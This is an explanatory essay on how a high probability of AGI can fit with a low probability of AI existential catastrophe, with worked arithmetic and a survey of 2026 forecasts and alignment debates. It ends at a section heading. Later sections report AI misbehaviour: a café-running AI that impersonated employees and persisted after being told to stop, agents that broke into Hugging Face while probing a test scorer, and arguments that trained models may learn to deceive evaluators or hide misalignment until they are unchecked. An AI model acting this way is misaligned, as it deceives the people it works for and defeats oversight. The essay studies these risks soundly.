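# How a low probability of AI existential catastrophe can fit with a high probability of AGI

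## The two probabilities and the arithmetic that links them

Long-range forecasts about artificial intelligence usually give two separate probabilities. The first is that people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. The second is that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many forecasters give AGI a high probability and catastrophe a low one.

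In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and experienced forecasters about both AGI and AI catastrophe. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. A few weeks later, the institute asked the panel how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert answered 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

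A person can assign a high probability to AGI and a low one to AI existential catastrophe without contradiction. Together, the two estimates limit how likely that person can think catastrophe is if AGI arrives, even if they have never stated that number. That conditional probability can be at most the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of AGI.

### The terms

A credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a probability. There are no past cases of AGI from which to calculate frequencies, so all the probabilities in this debate are credences, and two careful people can hold different ones. The rules of probability still apply, but they determine only which credences are consistent with each other.

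The probability of AGI depends on how AGI is defined. The panel's 80% refers to a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Strictly, it refers to more than half of the panellists agreeing that such a system exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews surveys in which AI researchers' median dates for two descriptions of human-level AI, one of which was "full automation of labor", differed by more than 69 years.

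Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts three outcomes as existential catastrophes: the death of every human, a collapse of civilization from which the survivors can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over civilization's direction. In the last case, people might remain numerous and even prosperous. All three outcomes are permanent, so a collapse that lasts for centuries but leaves a way to recover does not qualify. The probability of extinction alone can therefore be well below the probability of existential catastrophe.

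The overall risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by a stated date, whether or not AGI arrives. The conditional risk is the probability of such a catastrophe by a stated date, given that AGI arrives by a stated date. To estimate the conditional risk, a person considers only the futures with AGI and judges what share of their probability ends in catastrophe. McAleese (2022) connects the two risks in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, writing that the risk from superintelligent AI this century depends on how likely people are to create it this century and how likely a catastrophe is afterwards.

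### What a quoted "P(doom)" leaves open

In conversation and in the press, people often reduce all this to one number, their "P(doom)". The label doesn't show whether the number is an overall or a conditional risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, as saying in 2023 that he saw a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". He based this partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade. If his 20% is the overall risk for that decade, the conditional risk could be as high as 40%. If it is already conditional on AI reaching that level, the figure stays at 20%.

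Even writers who work on the subject list the two probabilities together. Under the heading of how likely superintelligent AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, McAleese gives 18% and 5% from two expert surveys and 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord. The survey figures are conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing. Ord's figure covers the whole twenty-first century, so it already allows for the chance that no such system arrives before 2100. Comparing it with the survey figures requires first dividing it by the probability of AGI.

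The largest surveys of AI researchers ask for both unconditional and conditional probabilities. In 2023 the surveyors asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment, without specifying a date or mentioning AGI. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2%, and a middle 90% from 0% to 70%. Another question in the series, reproduced on the prediction-market site Manifold in *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, asks respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence "will at some point exist" and divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*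 reports that in 2023, 38% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. That risk is conditional, again with no date, and the question names human extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. A journalist could fairly quote either result as the researchers' view of doom, even though the questions differ.

The time period also gets left out, though it should matter a great deal, because the probability that something happens by a given date can only grow as the date moves later. In the expert panel's rapid-progress world, the median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The researchers surveyed in 2023 seem less sensitive to dates. When the surveyors added a limit of one hundred years to the extinction question, the median was again 5%, and the mean was 14.4%. Perhaps the respondents expected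 that any catastrophe would come within a hundred years anyway. Or perhaps many of them were reporting a general level of worry, in which case leaving out the date had little effect on the survey, but the number is a poor one to use in a division.

"Doom" covers the widest range of outcomes. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, and that description may or may not include disasters that people recover from. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses "catastrophic" for outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of reaching that level within five years under business as usual. Forecasting panels use "global catastrophe"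 for the death of more than 10% of people within five years. That would kill hundreds of times as many people as the survey's million-death threshold, but it would not necessarily be existential. An existential catastrophe could also happen without any deaths, through permanent disempowerment.

Extra conditions can also enter a question unnoticed. The organisers of a public debate at Harvard adapted the 2023 extinction question and added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their audience gave a mean of 50.5% before the event, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. The added word can't account for the whole gap, because the audience chose to attend, the answer format differed, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. But nobody can say how much of the gap comes from opinion and how much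 from wording, so the two groups are hard to compare.

Agreement on a number does not make an unclear question clear. Kauk put the undated 2023 question to 241 large language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, but that 10% still has no date attached. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published figures, and 18% of their explanations mention surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Estimates can also differ widely when the question is clear. In a 2022 tournament that fixed its definitions in advance, domain experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range questions) differed roughly tenfold.

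### From the two numbers to a ceiling

Write A for "AGI arrives by the end of the period" and X for "an existential catastrophe from AI happens by the end of the period". The period is the same in both, for example from now to 2100. Every future either contains AGI or does not, so the overall risk splits into two parts:

P(X) = P(A) · P(X|A) + P(not A) · P(X|not A)

This is the law of total probability. P(X) is the overall risk, and P(A) is the probability of AGI. P(X|A) is the conditional risk, meaning the risk if AGI arrives in time, and P(X|not A) is the risk from AI if AGI does not arrive in time. Each product multiplies the probability of one kind of future by the risk in that future, which gives the part of the overall risk that comes from it.

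Neither slice can be negative. If the one without AGI disappears from the sum, what is left can only be smaller than the total or equal to it:

P(X) ≥ P(A) · P(X|A)

Dividing both sides by P(A), which is allowed whenever AGI has some chance of arriving, gives the ceiling on the conditional risk:

P(X|A) ≤ P(X) / P(A)

The conditional risk is at most the overall risk divided by the probability of AGI. The table gives this maximum for some common figures.

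| Overall risk | AGI at 10% | AGI at 50% | AGI at 80% | AGI at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.125% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 1.25% | 1.11% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 6.25% | 5.56% |

If the overall risk of existential catastrophe from AI is 1% and the chance of AGI is 80%, then out of 1,000 equally likely futures, AGI arrives in 800 and 10 end in an existential catastrophe from AI. If all 10 catastrophes happen in futures with AGI, the risk given AGI is 10 in 800, or 1.25%. If some happen in futures without AGI, the risk given AGI is lower, so 1.25% is the maximum. A person who holds these two figures must therefore be at least 98.75% confident (odds of at least 79 to 1) that, if AGI arrives, no existential catastrophe from AI will follow within the period.

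The ceiling is informative when the overall risk is small compared with the chance of AGI, as it is in most of the table. But someone who gives AGI a 4% chance and puts the overall risk at 5% gets a ceiling of 125%, which rules out nothing. Most of the worry in that case might be about misuse of weaker systems.

### Catastrophes without AGI

The earlier calculation set the probability of an AI catastrophe without AGI to zero for simplicity, but AI could in principle cause an existential catastrophe without matching humans at nearly everything. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human misuse can do severe harm through systems with little autonomy, and that more limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. They also divide existential risk into outcomes that come with a civilization-scale catastrophe and outcomes that don't,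 such as gradual disempowerment. They add the probabilities of the two parts, and the second has to stay in the sum unless someone explicitly assumes it is zero. Likewise, a sum over futures with and without AGI has to include the risk without AGI unless someone explicitly assumes that risk is zero.

Solving the identity for the conditional risk shows the effect:

P(X|A) = [P(X) − P(not A) · P(X|not A)] / P(A)

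For a given overall risk and chance of AGI, the more risk a person assigns to futures without AGI, the less they can assign to futures with it. Suppose the overall risk of existential catastrophe from AI is still 1% and the chance of AGI is still 80%, but AI carries a 0.5% risk if AGI does not arrive. Futures without AGI have a probability of 20%, so they account for 0.1 percentage points of the overall risk. Dividing the remaining 0.9 points by 0.8 gives a conditional risk of 1.125% if AGI does arrive, compared with 1.25% if futures without AGI carried no risk. If the risk without AGI were 5%, those futures would account for the whole 1%, and the conditional risk would have to be zero.

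The size of the non-AGI slice is hard to estimate. For a slow-progress world, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 0.08% for an AI-related global catastrophe by 2030. The 2% figure for the same world by 2100 doesn't isolate the risk without AGI, because AGI could still arrive in the seventy years after 2030. Both figures also concern mass death, not existential catastrophe. Still, they suggest that forecasters put the slice above zero.

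For anyone who thinks that AGI makes an existential catastrophe from AI more likely, the conditional risk also has a lower limit. The overall risk is a weighted average of the risk with AGI and the lower risk without it, so the conditional risk must be at least as high as the overall risk. If the overall risk is 1% and the probability of AGI is 80%, the conditional risk must be between 1% and 1.25%. If the probability of AGI is only 10%, the range is 1% to 10%. A forecaster who gives AGI a high probability must therefore put the conditional risk close to the overall risk.

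### What a fixed overall risk costs

Hold the overall risk at 1% and let the chance of AGI rise. At a 10% chance of AGI, 90% confidence in a good outcome is enough. At 50% the required confidence is 98%, at 80% it is 98.75%, and at 90% it is about 98.9%. Each rise in the chance of AGI has to be paid for with more confidence that AGI will go well. ("Well" means only the absence of an existential catastrophe from AI. It is compatible with a great deal of misery.)

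The ceiling falls fastest when the probability of AGI is low. Raising the chance of AGI from 10% to 50% lowers the ceiling from 10% to 2%. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowers the ceiling only from 2% to 1.11%, and even certainty of AGI would leave it at 1%. So for people who already think AGI is probable, whether they put it at 80% or 95% makes little difference to the ceiling.

A forecaster can make this trade-off without noticing. Suppose she once thought that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if it did, and so put the overall risk at 1%, ignoring futures without AGI. Then AI progress persuades her to raise the chance of AGI to 80%. If she has learned nothing new about how safe AGI would be, her conditional risk is still 10%, and her overall risk should now be 8%. If she keeps the overall risk at 1%, she has cut her conditional risk to 1.25%.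 She may have good reasons for that cut, but she does need them, even though an unchanged forecast looks as if it needs no justification.

Her starting point also shows that someone can estimate a low overall risk without dismissing AGI or being confident that it would be safe. Ten per cent times 10% is 1%, and so is 20% times 5% or 25% times 4%. A person can therefore arrive at 1% by thinking that AGI is fairly unlikely in the period and that it would probably, but not almost certainly, go well.

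The lower the overall risk, the lower at least one of the two probabilities must be. For an overall risk of 1%, either the chance of AGI or the conditional risk must be 10% or lower, because if both were above 10%, their product alone would exceed 1%. This threshold is the square root of the overall risk, so it is about 22% for an overall risk of 5% and about 3.2% for 0.1%. Someone who puts the overall risk at one in a million must give at most a one in a thousand chance either to AGI arriving in the period or to catastrophe following it.

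### When figures contradict each other

A probability of AGI and an overall risk of catastrophe can never contradict each other on their own, because at least one consistent set of beliefs fits any such pair. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is the same with AGI as without it, and therefore equal to the overall risk. With 80% for AGI and 1% overall, the identity becomes 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 1% = 1%, and it holds for every other pair in the same way. These beliefs may be odd, since few people think that AGI would make no difference to the risk from AI, but they are not incoherent. Anyone who accuses a forecaster of contradiction based on the two numbers alone is assuming a third without stating it.

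The third number is the conditional risk, which is the chance that AGI leads to existential catastrophe by 2100 if it arrives by then. Suppose the forecaster puts this at 10%, the chance of AGI by 2100 at 80%, and the overall risk by 2100 at 1%. These numbers contradict each other, because futures with AGI alone contribute 80% of 10%, or 8%, to the overall risk. She can raise the overall risk to at least 8%, lower the chance of AGI to at most 10%, or lower the conditional risk to at most 1.25%. She can also change all three by smaller amounts. For example, an overall risk of 3%, a 60% chance of AGI and a conditional risk of 5% are consistent if futures without AGI carry no risk.

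A conditional risk can also be suspiciously low. Suppose a forecaster puts the overall risk of AI existential catastrophe at 5%, the probability of AGI at 80%, and the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives at 0.1%. Futures with AGI then account for only 0.08 percentage points of the overall risk. The other 4.92 must come from the 20% of futures without AGI, where the risk from AI would have to be nearly 25%. These estimates are coherent, but they imply that weaker AI is hundreds of times more dangerous than AGI, and a forecaster who doesn't believe that would want to recheck them.

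The ways to combine a high chance of AGI with a low risk of catastrophe all follow from the inequality P(A) · P(X|A) ≤ P(X). If someone's estimate of P(X) is small, there are four possibilities: their P(A) is small, their P(X|A) is small, they use A or X to mean different things in the two figures, or they have a figure wrong.

- AGI is unlikely within the period. The conditional risk can then be large: a 5% chance of AGI and an overall risk of 1% leave room for a conditional risk of 20%. The person may still think AGI very likely at some later date.
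- AGI is likely within the period and will very probably go well. This accepts the ceiling as it stands, and the person needs grounds for confidence of 98.75% or whatever the division requires.
- The figures describe different events or dates. Somebody might give 80% for AGI by 2100 and 1% for human extinction by 2050. Dividing the 1% by the 80% puts no limit on the risk of permanent disempowerment, or on anything that happens after 2050. Sienicki and Sienicki give the general warning that estimates with different conditions, time horizons or endpoints cannot be combined directly.
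- One of the figures has to change. This is what remains for a person who means the same events and the same dates throughout, thinks AGI likely, and cannot honestly claim the confidence that the ceiling demands. The arithmetic is no help in choosing which figure to move.

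## Holding that AGI is unlikely within the period

Someone who thinks AGI will probably not arrive within the period can put the overall risk very low without believing anything reassuring about AGI itself. Suppose she gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving by the end of the period, and a 10% chance of leading to existential catastrophe if it does. Futures with AGI then add only 0.4 percentage points to her estimate of the overall risk.

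*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the most detailed defence of such a position, and puts the chance at 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, a bioinformatician working in AI at the drug company GSK and a research engineer at OpenAI, agree that AGI is a potential existential threat and worth worrying about now. Even if transformative AGI were certain to destroy humanity, a 0.4% chance of it would add only 0.4 percentage points to the risk by 2043.

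### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for an essay contest whose judges gave AGI a chance of roughly 10% to 45% by 2043. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They call this "transformative AGI", set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including any robot body the work needs, and require deployment at scale by 2043. An AI with human-level intelligence that wrote best-selling books and advised governments would not count if it needed very large computing resources to run.

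The paper then lists ten things that must all happen, estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. It repeats the calculation for 2100 to show that the method can also give a high probability.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
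| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 90% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 41% |

The learning step is needed because people acquire most skills through repeated attempts, each building on the last. An AI chef that learns from each soufflé before baking the next cannot bake a hundred any faster than a human chef can. If AGIs had to learn every trade that way, they would need decades of training after their invention. There would be time for that by 2100, so a forecast for that date does not need the step.

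The cost step lowers the overall probability most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and from this that a human-level AGI on 2023 hardware might cost about $1 million an hour. Reaching $25 an hour would require an improvement of nearly five orders of magnitude. They expect no more than about two from hardware, so most of the 16% they give this step depends on the possibility that AGI needs far less computation than a brain.

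Sanders and his co-author admit that multiplying ten uncertain steps nearly always gives a small number. The steps also have to be kept in a consistent order. A critic objected to Sanders in an online exchange that the paper raises the odds of war and engineered pandemics on the assumption that AGI already exists, yet also seems to count disasters that strike before AGI does. Sanders replied that he and his co-author expect AGI to come before transformative AGI. The objection looks right to me in principle, but accepting it would not produce a high estimate, because removing all five derailments, including war and pandemics, raises the total only from 0.4% to about 1.1%.

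The strict definition causes a bigger problem for anyone who wants to infer a low existential risk from the 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish catastrophes in which AIs do ordinary work in bulk from catastrophes in which a superintelligence does one exceptional thing, such as designing a lethal virus. They acknowledge that cost hardly matters for a single act. A superhuman system that costs $10,000 an hour might therefore be able to cause an existential catastrophe, even though it is too expensive to count as transformative AGI. This danger falls within the futures "without AGI", to which they give a probability of 99.6%. Even a 1% risk in those futures would exceed the most that transformative AGI could contribute by 2043, which is 0.4%. To support their closing remark that existential risk will not be a pressing concern within twenty years, they would need to estimate the risk in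 these futures too.

### The steps after three years

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence on AI progress. Much of that evidence is relevant to particular rows of the table.

The cost estimate now looks too pessimistic, at least for some work. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures which software tasks they can complete and how long the same tasks take a human professional. Wiblin reports that an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that the models' costs on METR's tasks have stayed at about 3% of the human cost as the tasks have grown longer. This doesn't refute the $1 million figure, which was for a system that can do everything a person can. But assuming that a system needs as much computation as a brain has turned out to be a poor way to estimate the cost of a day's programming.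 Raising the probability of this step from 16% to 80%, with the others unchanged, would bring the total to 2%.

The evidence on the learning step is split. AI companies now train models on problems that a computer can check automatically, letting the model make many attempts and reinforcing whatever led to success. This avoids slow, sequential trial and error in coding and mathematics. It helps much less where results take months to appear, the case that most worried Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

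They also thought the algorithms lacked something fundamental, and listed continuous learning and planning among GPT-4's weaknesses. Coding agents still became widely useful in late 2025, though Wiblin saw no progress on continuous learning. Perhaps AGI doesn't need continuous learning, or perhaps an AI can do a programmer's job without it but not a manager's.

Chip production has grown quickly, with AI companies and their computing suppliers investing perhaps $600 billion in 2026. But Wiblin adds that the number of machines able to print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. Renting an H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50% more in mid-2026 than in December 2025. Deliberate delay may also have become more likely, since more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a call for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development.

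In response to all this, someone might raise the probabilities for algorithms to 80%, learning to 70%, costs to 60% and chip production to 70%, while leaving those for robots and derailments unchanged. The total would then be about 5%, or about 9% without the requirement for robots. A person who accepts the ten steps can therefore raise their estimates considerably because of the last three years and still think transformative AGI by 2043 unlikely. Much larger estimates come from people who think some of the steps are unnecessary, or that early AI will speed up the rest.

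### Doubts about language models

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He grants that they are good at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but the physical world is much less predictable. His favourite evidence, quoted in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (The Korea Times, 2026), is that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere, though teenagers learn to drive in hours.

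LeCun also compares the text used to train a large model with the visual data a young child takes in, according to the Chinese news report *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A token is roughly a word and takes up about three bytes, so the total is somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

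The calculation shows that text is a small part of what people learn from, but not that the missing part is essential for most cognitive work. Counting bytes also ignores how much of what people see repeats from one moment to the next. A more important limit for forecasting is that LeCun's claim concerns only one route to AGI. His company, AMI Labs, is building "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves and predict the consequences of actions. If he is right that the current route is a dead end and that world models are the alternative, AGI may still arrive within the century. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who share many of his doubts, warn that to show a technology won't arrive, a forecaster has to rule out every path to it, including the ones nobody has imagined yet.

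Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough by themselves. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports his claim that AI companies have quietly conceded the point since late 2023 by surrounding their models with conventional software. When Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant Claude Code, outside researchers estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the program carries out actions specified by the model. Marcus may well be right that combining neural networks with conventional software works better, but AGI is defined by what a system can do, so a hybrid counts as much as a pure neural network. If companies have already added what he thought was missing, his argument gives some reason to expect AGI sooner.

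LeCun pairs his doubts with a low estimate of the danger. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the words "zero concerns" from him in October 2026. But another researcher could accept everything he says about language models and still think that a successful world model would be extremely dangerous.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

Doubters can also point to the gap between test scores and economic results. Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become 'WeWork Of AI'* reports that Marcus cites a Bank of England study of about 10,000 decision-makers, which found limited productivity gains so far. Wiblin describes the same gap on a smaller scale. On GDPval, a set of well-specified professional tasks, graders prefer a human's answer to one from the model Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time, though the graders are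 AIs. But when Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On a new test built from a month's worth of messy office work, the best model fully completed a task only about 3% of the time.

These results are evidence against the imminent replacement of whole jobs, but weaker evidence about 2043, let alone 2100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, so one would expect low productivity gains in 2026 whether AI is going to stall or is following the usual course of a major technology. Meanwhile, customers were already paying OpenAI and Anthropic a combined annualised total of over $50 billion by mid-2026, and this revenue had been growing at an annualised rate of 700% over six months.

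The capability measures have kept rising. The length of software task that models complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every four months since mid-2024, compared with every seven months before, and the best models now often complete tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. METR has run out of tasks long enough to measure these models properly. By Wiblin's reading, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than it did before, though other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration.

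Wiblin gives several reasons for caution about the METR figures. The tasks are clean and checkable, the human comparison is with professionals new to the code, and models never complete about a third of the tasks at the length where they succeed half the time overall. Nobody has measured whether progress on messy work is catching up with progress on clean work. If training on checkable problems also improves judgement on open-ended ones, a few more years of the present trend might be enough to reach AGI. If it doesn't, AI could become superhuman at programming and still be unable to run a café. Wiblin shortened his own timeline by about a year in 2026, but he still sees a real chance that progress will be slow into the mid-2030s.

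Forecasts have moved much more than that. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033 as of February 2026. In 2020 their median had been fifty years away. By late July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed a median of October 2032. Their definition includes robotics but no test of long independent projects, so a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. (In 2022, superforecasters using the same definition gave only a 25% chance by the late 2040s.)

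Past forecasts have missed in both directions. Of 31 predictions about self-driving cars that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected, 27 had proved too optimistic by 2023. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. This record justifies wide uncertainty about AGI, which is hard to reconcile with a chance of only a few per cent over a period as long as the rest of the century.

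### When the chance of AGI rises

The forecaster in the earlier example now gives AGI a 4% chance by 2100 and still puts the conditional risk at 10%. The evidence of 2026 then persuades her that AGI is likely after all. The table leaves out the risk from AI in futures without AGI.

| Chance of AGI | Overall risk if the conditional risk stays at 10% | Conditional risk if the overall risk stays at 0.4% |
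|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% | 4% |
| 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 40% | 4% | 1% |
| 80% | 8% | 0.5% |

If she has learned only that AGI is more likely, she should move down the middle column, and her overall risk should rise from 0.4% to 8%. If she raises her probability of AGI to 80% but leaves the overall risk at 0.4%, she has cut her estimate of the risk given AGI by a factor of twenty. Including a 0.1% risk in futures without AGI barely changes this, since the overall risk then rises from about 0.5% to just over 8%.

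Some cuts to the conditional risk are justified, most simply when the definition of AGI changes. If she used to require cheap robots and now counts any system that can do desk work, the probability she gives AGI may rise sharply even though she expects the same future as before. Her estimate of the overall risk should stay the same, and the conditional risk should fall, because the wider definition includes many futures she already considered fairly safe.

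She may also have learned which kind of AGI is coming. Suppose her original 4% came entirely from some unknown future design with a 10% risk, and the extra 76 percentage points come from language models, which she considers easier to test and correct. If she puts the risk from language models at 2%, they add about 1.5 points to her overall risk, raising it from 0.4% to 1.9%. Her risk conditional on AGI falls from 10% to 2.4%, which is a large and defensible cut. But to keep her overall risk at 0.4%, she would have to put the risk from language models at zero.

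Evidence about capability can also make AGI look more dangerous. The AI that ran the Stockholm café impersonated an employee to apply for an alcohol licence, and when its operators told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. One café is weak evidence about existential risk, but a forecaster who counts its survival as evidence of progress should also count the impersonation as evidence of danger.

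I suspect people often skip this reasoning. They revise their AGI forecasts whenever a new model appears but leave their figure for catastrophe unchanged, because they use it only to mean "very unlikely". A forecaster can catch the oversight by writing down her estimate of the risk of catastrophe given AGI, before and after the revision, and naming the evidence that changed it.

### A low chance by one date

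The ten-step estimate also shows how much a low chance of AGI can depend on the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give 0.4% by 2043 and 41% by 2100, about a hundred times as much, using the same definition and the same method. At a constant conditional risk of 10%, transformative AGI would contribute 0.04 percentage points to the overall risk by 2043 and 4.1 points by 2100. (The conditional risk may itself depend on when AGI arrives.)

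Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's low probability of AGI by 2043 may be the right figure for a decision that concerns only the next two decades. Over the century, however, even they could not rely on the absence of AGI to keep the overall risk low. With a 41% chance of AGI by 2100, an overall risk of 1% requires the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives to be no more than about 2.4%. They think the low probability for 2043 gives AI safety work time to proceed, and the later risk then depends on how people use that time.

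## Holding that AGI is likely and will very probably go well

With AGI at 80% and the overall risk at 1%, a forecaster needs 98.75% confidence that AGI will go well, so she has to rule out nearly all the bad outcomes. Four claims could help her do it:

- AI systems end up with acceptable goals, either by default or after modest work.
- Failures show up early, and people correct them.
- High cognitive ability does not turn into decisive power over the world.
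- Even severe failures stop short of an existential catastrophe.

An AI with bad goals can cause an existential catastrophe only if nobody corrects it in time, it gains enough power, and the damage is permanent. All of the claims would therefore have to be wrong for this to happen, so a person can have some doubts about each and still reach a low estimate. But the claims mostly concern AIs that act against their developers' wishes. People could also misuse an obedient AI, or hand over so many decisions to AIs that humanity slowly loses its influence.

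### Acceptable goals with modest work

In "AI is easy to control" (2023), Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that alignment, which means giving an AI the goals its developers intend, is tractable. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023), who is more pessimistic, quotes and disputes several steps of their argument in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

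Pope and Belrose argue that developers should be better at instilling values in a neural network than parents are at instilling them in children, because developers have much more control. Parents cannot observe or edit a child's brain. They have only role models, rewards and punishments, yet most people absorb the values of their culture fairly well. Developers can read every number that determines a network's behaviour and adjust all of them by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly shifts each number slightly in whatever direction improves the network's performance in training.

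Pope and Belrose argue that gradient descent should also remove hidden hostility. If part of a network were used for secretly planning to kill people, training would convert that part into something that improves performance. Unlike psychologists studying people, developers can also test a network in many simulated situations and reset its memory each time, so that it cannot adapt to the tests.

In the comments on Byrnes's post, another researcher, Sam Marks, accepts much of this and agrees that AIs should have little difficulty imitating human value judgements, but he worries about what the training rewards. If evaluators reward answers that look good to them, a capable AI may learn to produce such answers even when they contain errors too subtle for the evaluators to notice. Or if users press a thumbs-up button whenever they are happy with an answer, an AI that aims to make users happy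 gets the same reward as one that aims to get the button pressed. Gradient descent makes this worse, because it strengthens whatever led to the reward. Marks adds that such deception might appear suddenly, since it is rewarded only once an AI is good at it.

Something similar to what Marks describes happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. That aim is very different from wanting to harm anyone, but it is also far from what OpenAI intended, although agents in a hacking test are more likely than most to break into things.

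Byrnes mainly objects that the essay applies only to AIs trained much like today's language models. He expects AGI to work more like a brain, which keeps learning as it thinks. A person can keep a secret desire for years, so the brain's learning process evidently doesn't overwrite everything that goes unused. An AI that learns from experience also changes slightly whenever it reads something new, which casts doubt on every earlier test.

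Belrose replied that the argument requires only that developers adjust the network directly, whatever its design. They can include the continued learning in their tests, interrupt the AI's reasoning whenever they like, and restore an earlier version. This answers the point about testing fairly well, as long as developers can tell from the results what an AI is aiming at. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* questions whether they can, on the grounds that having all of a network's numbers is very different from understanding them, and that research into what they mean is slow.

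Pope and Belrose extend their argument to superhuman AI by assuming that each generation of controllable AIs will help people control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, also commenting on Byrnes's post, thinks this works if each generation actually aligns its successor. But developers might manage only safeguards that prevent an AI from doing serious damage while they use its work. If all AIs smarter than people were secretly misaligned and waited until nobody could check what they did, these safeguards would work for a while and then fail at the worst time. Greenblatt puts the risk from AIs with merely human abilities, running in huge numbers at high speed, at about 15% if developers continue on their default course. He and Marks both think a risk estimate below 1% is too optimistic without a fuller account of how people would handle superhuman systems.

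Even complete success at alignment would leave other dangers. Belrose has explained that the 1% excludes misuse. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, which makes dangerous technologies easier to create even if no AI goes rogue. Byrnes points out that people may also decline to use an easy solution to alignment. Someone who wants to win a war or get rich might deliberately build an AI that pursues that goal above everything else, and a few people would do it just to see what happens.

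### Failures that people notice and correct

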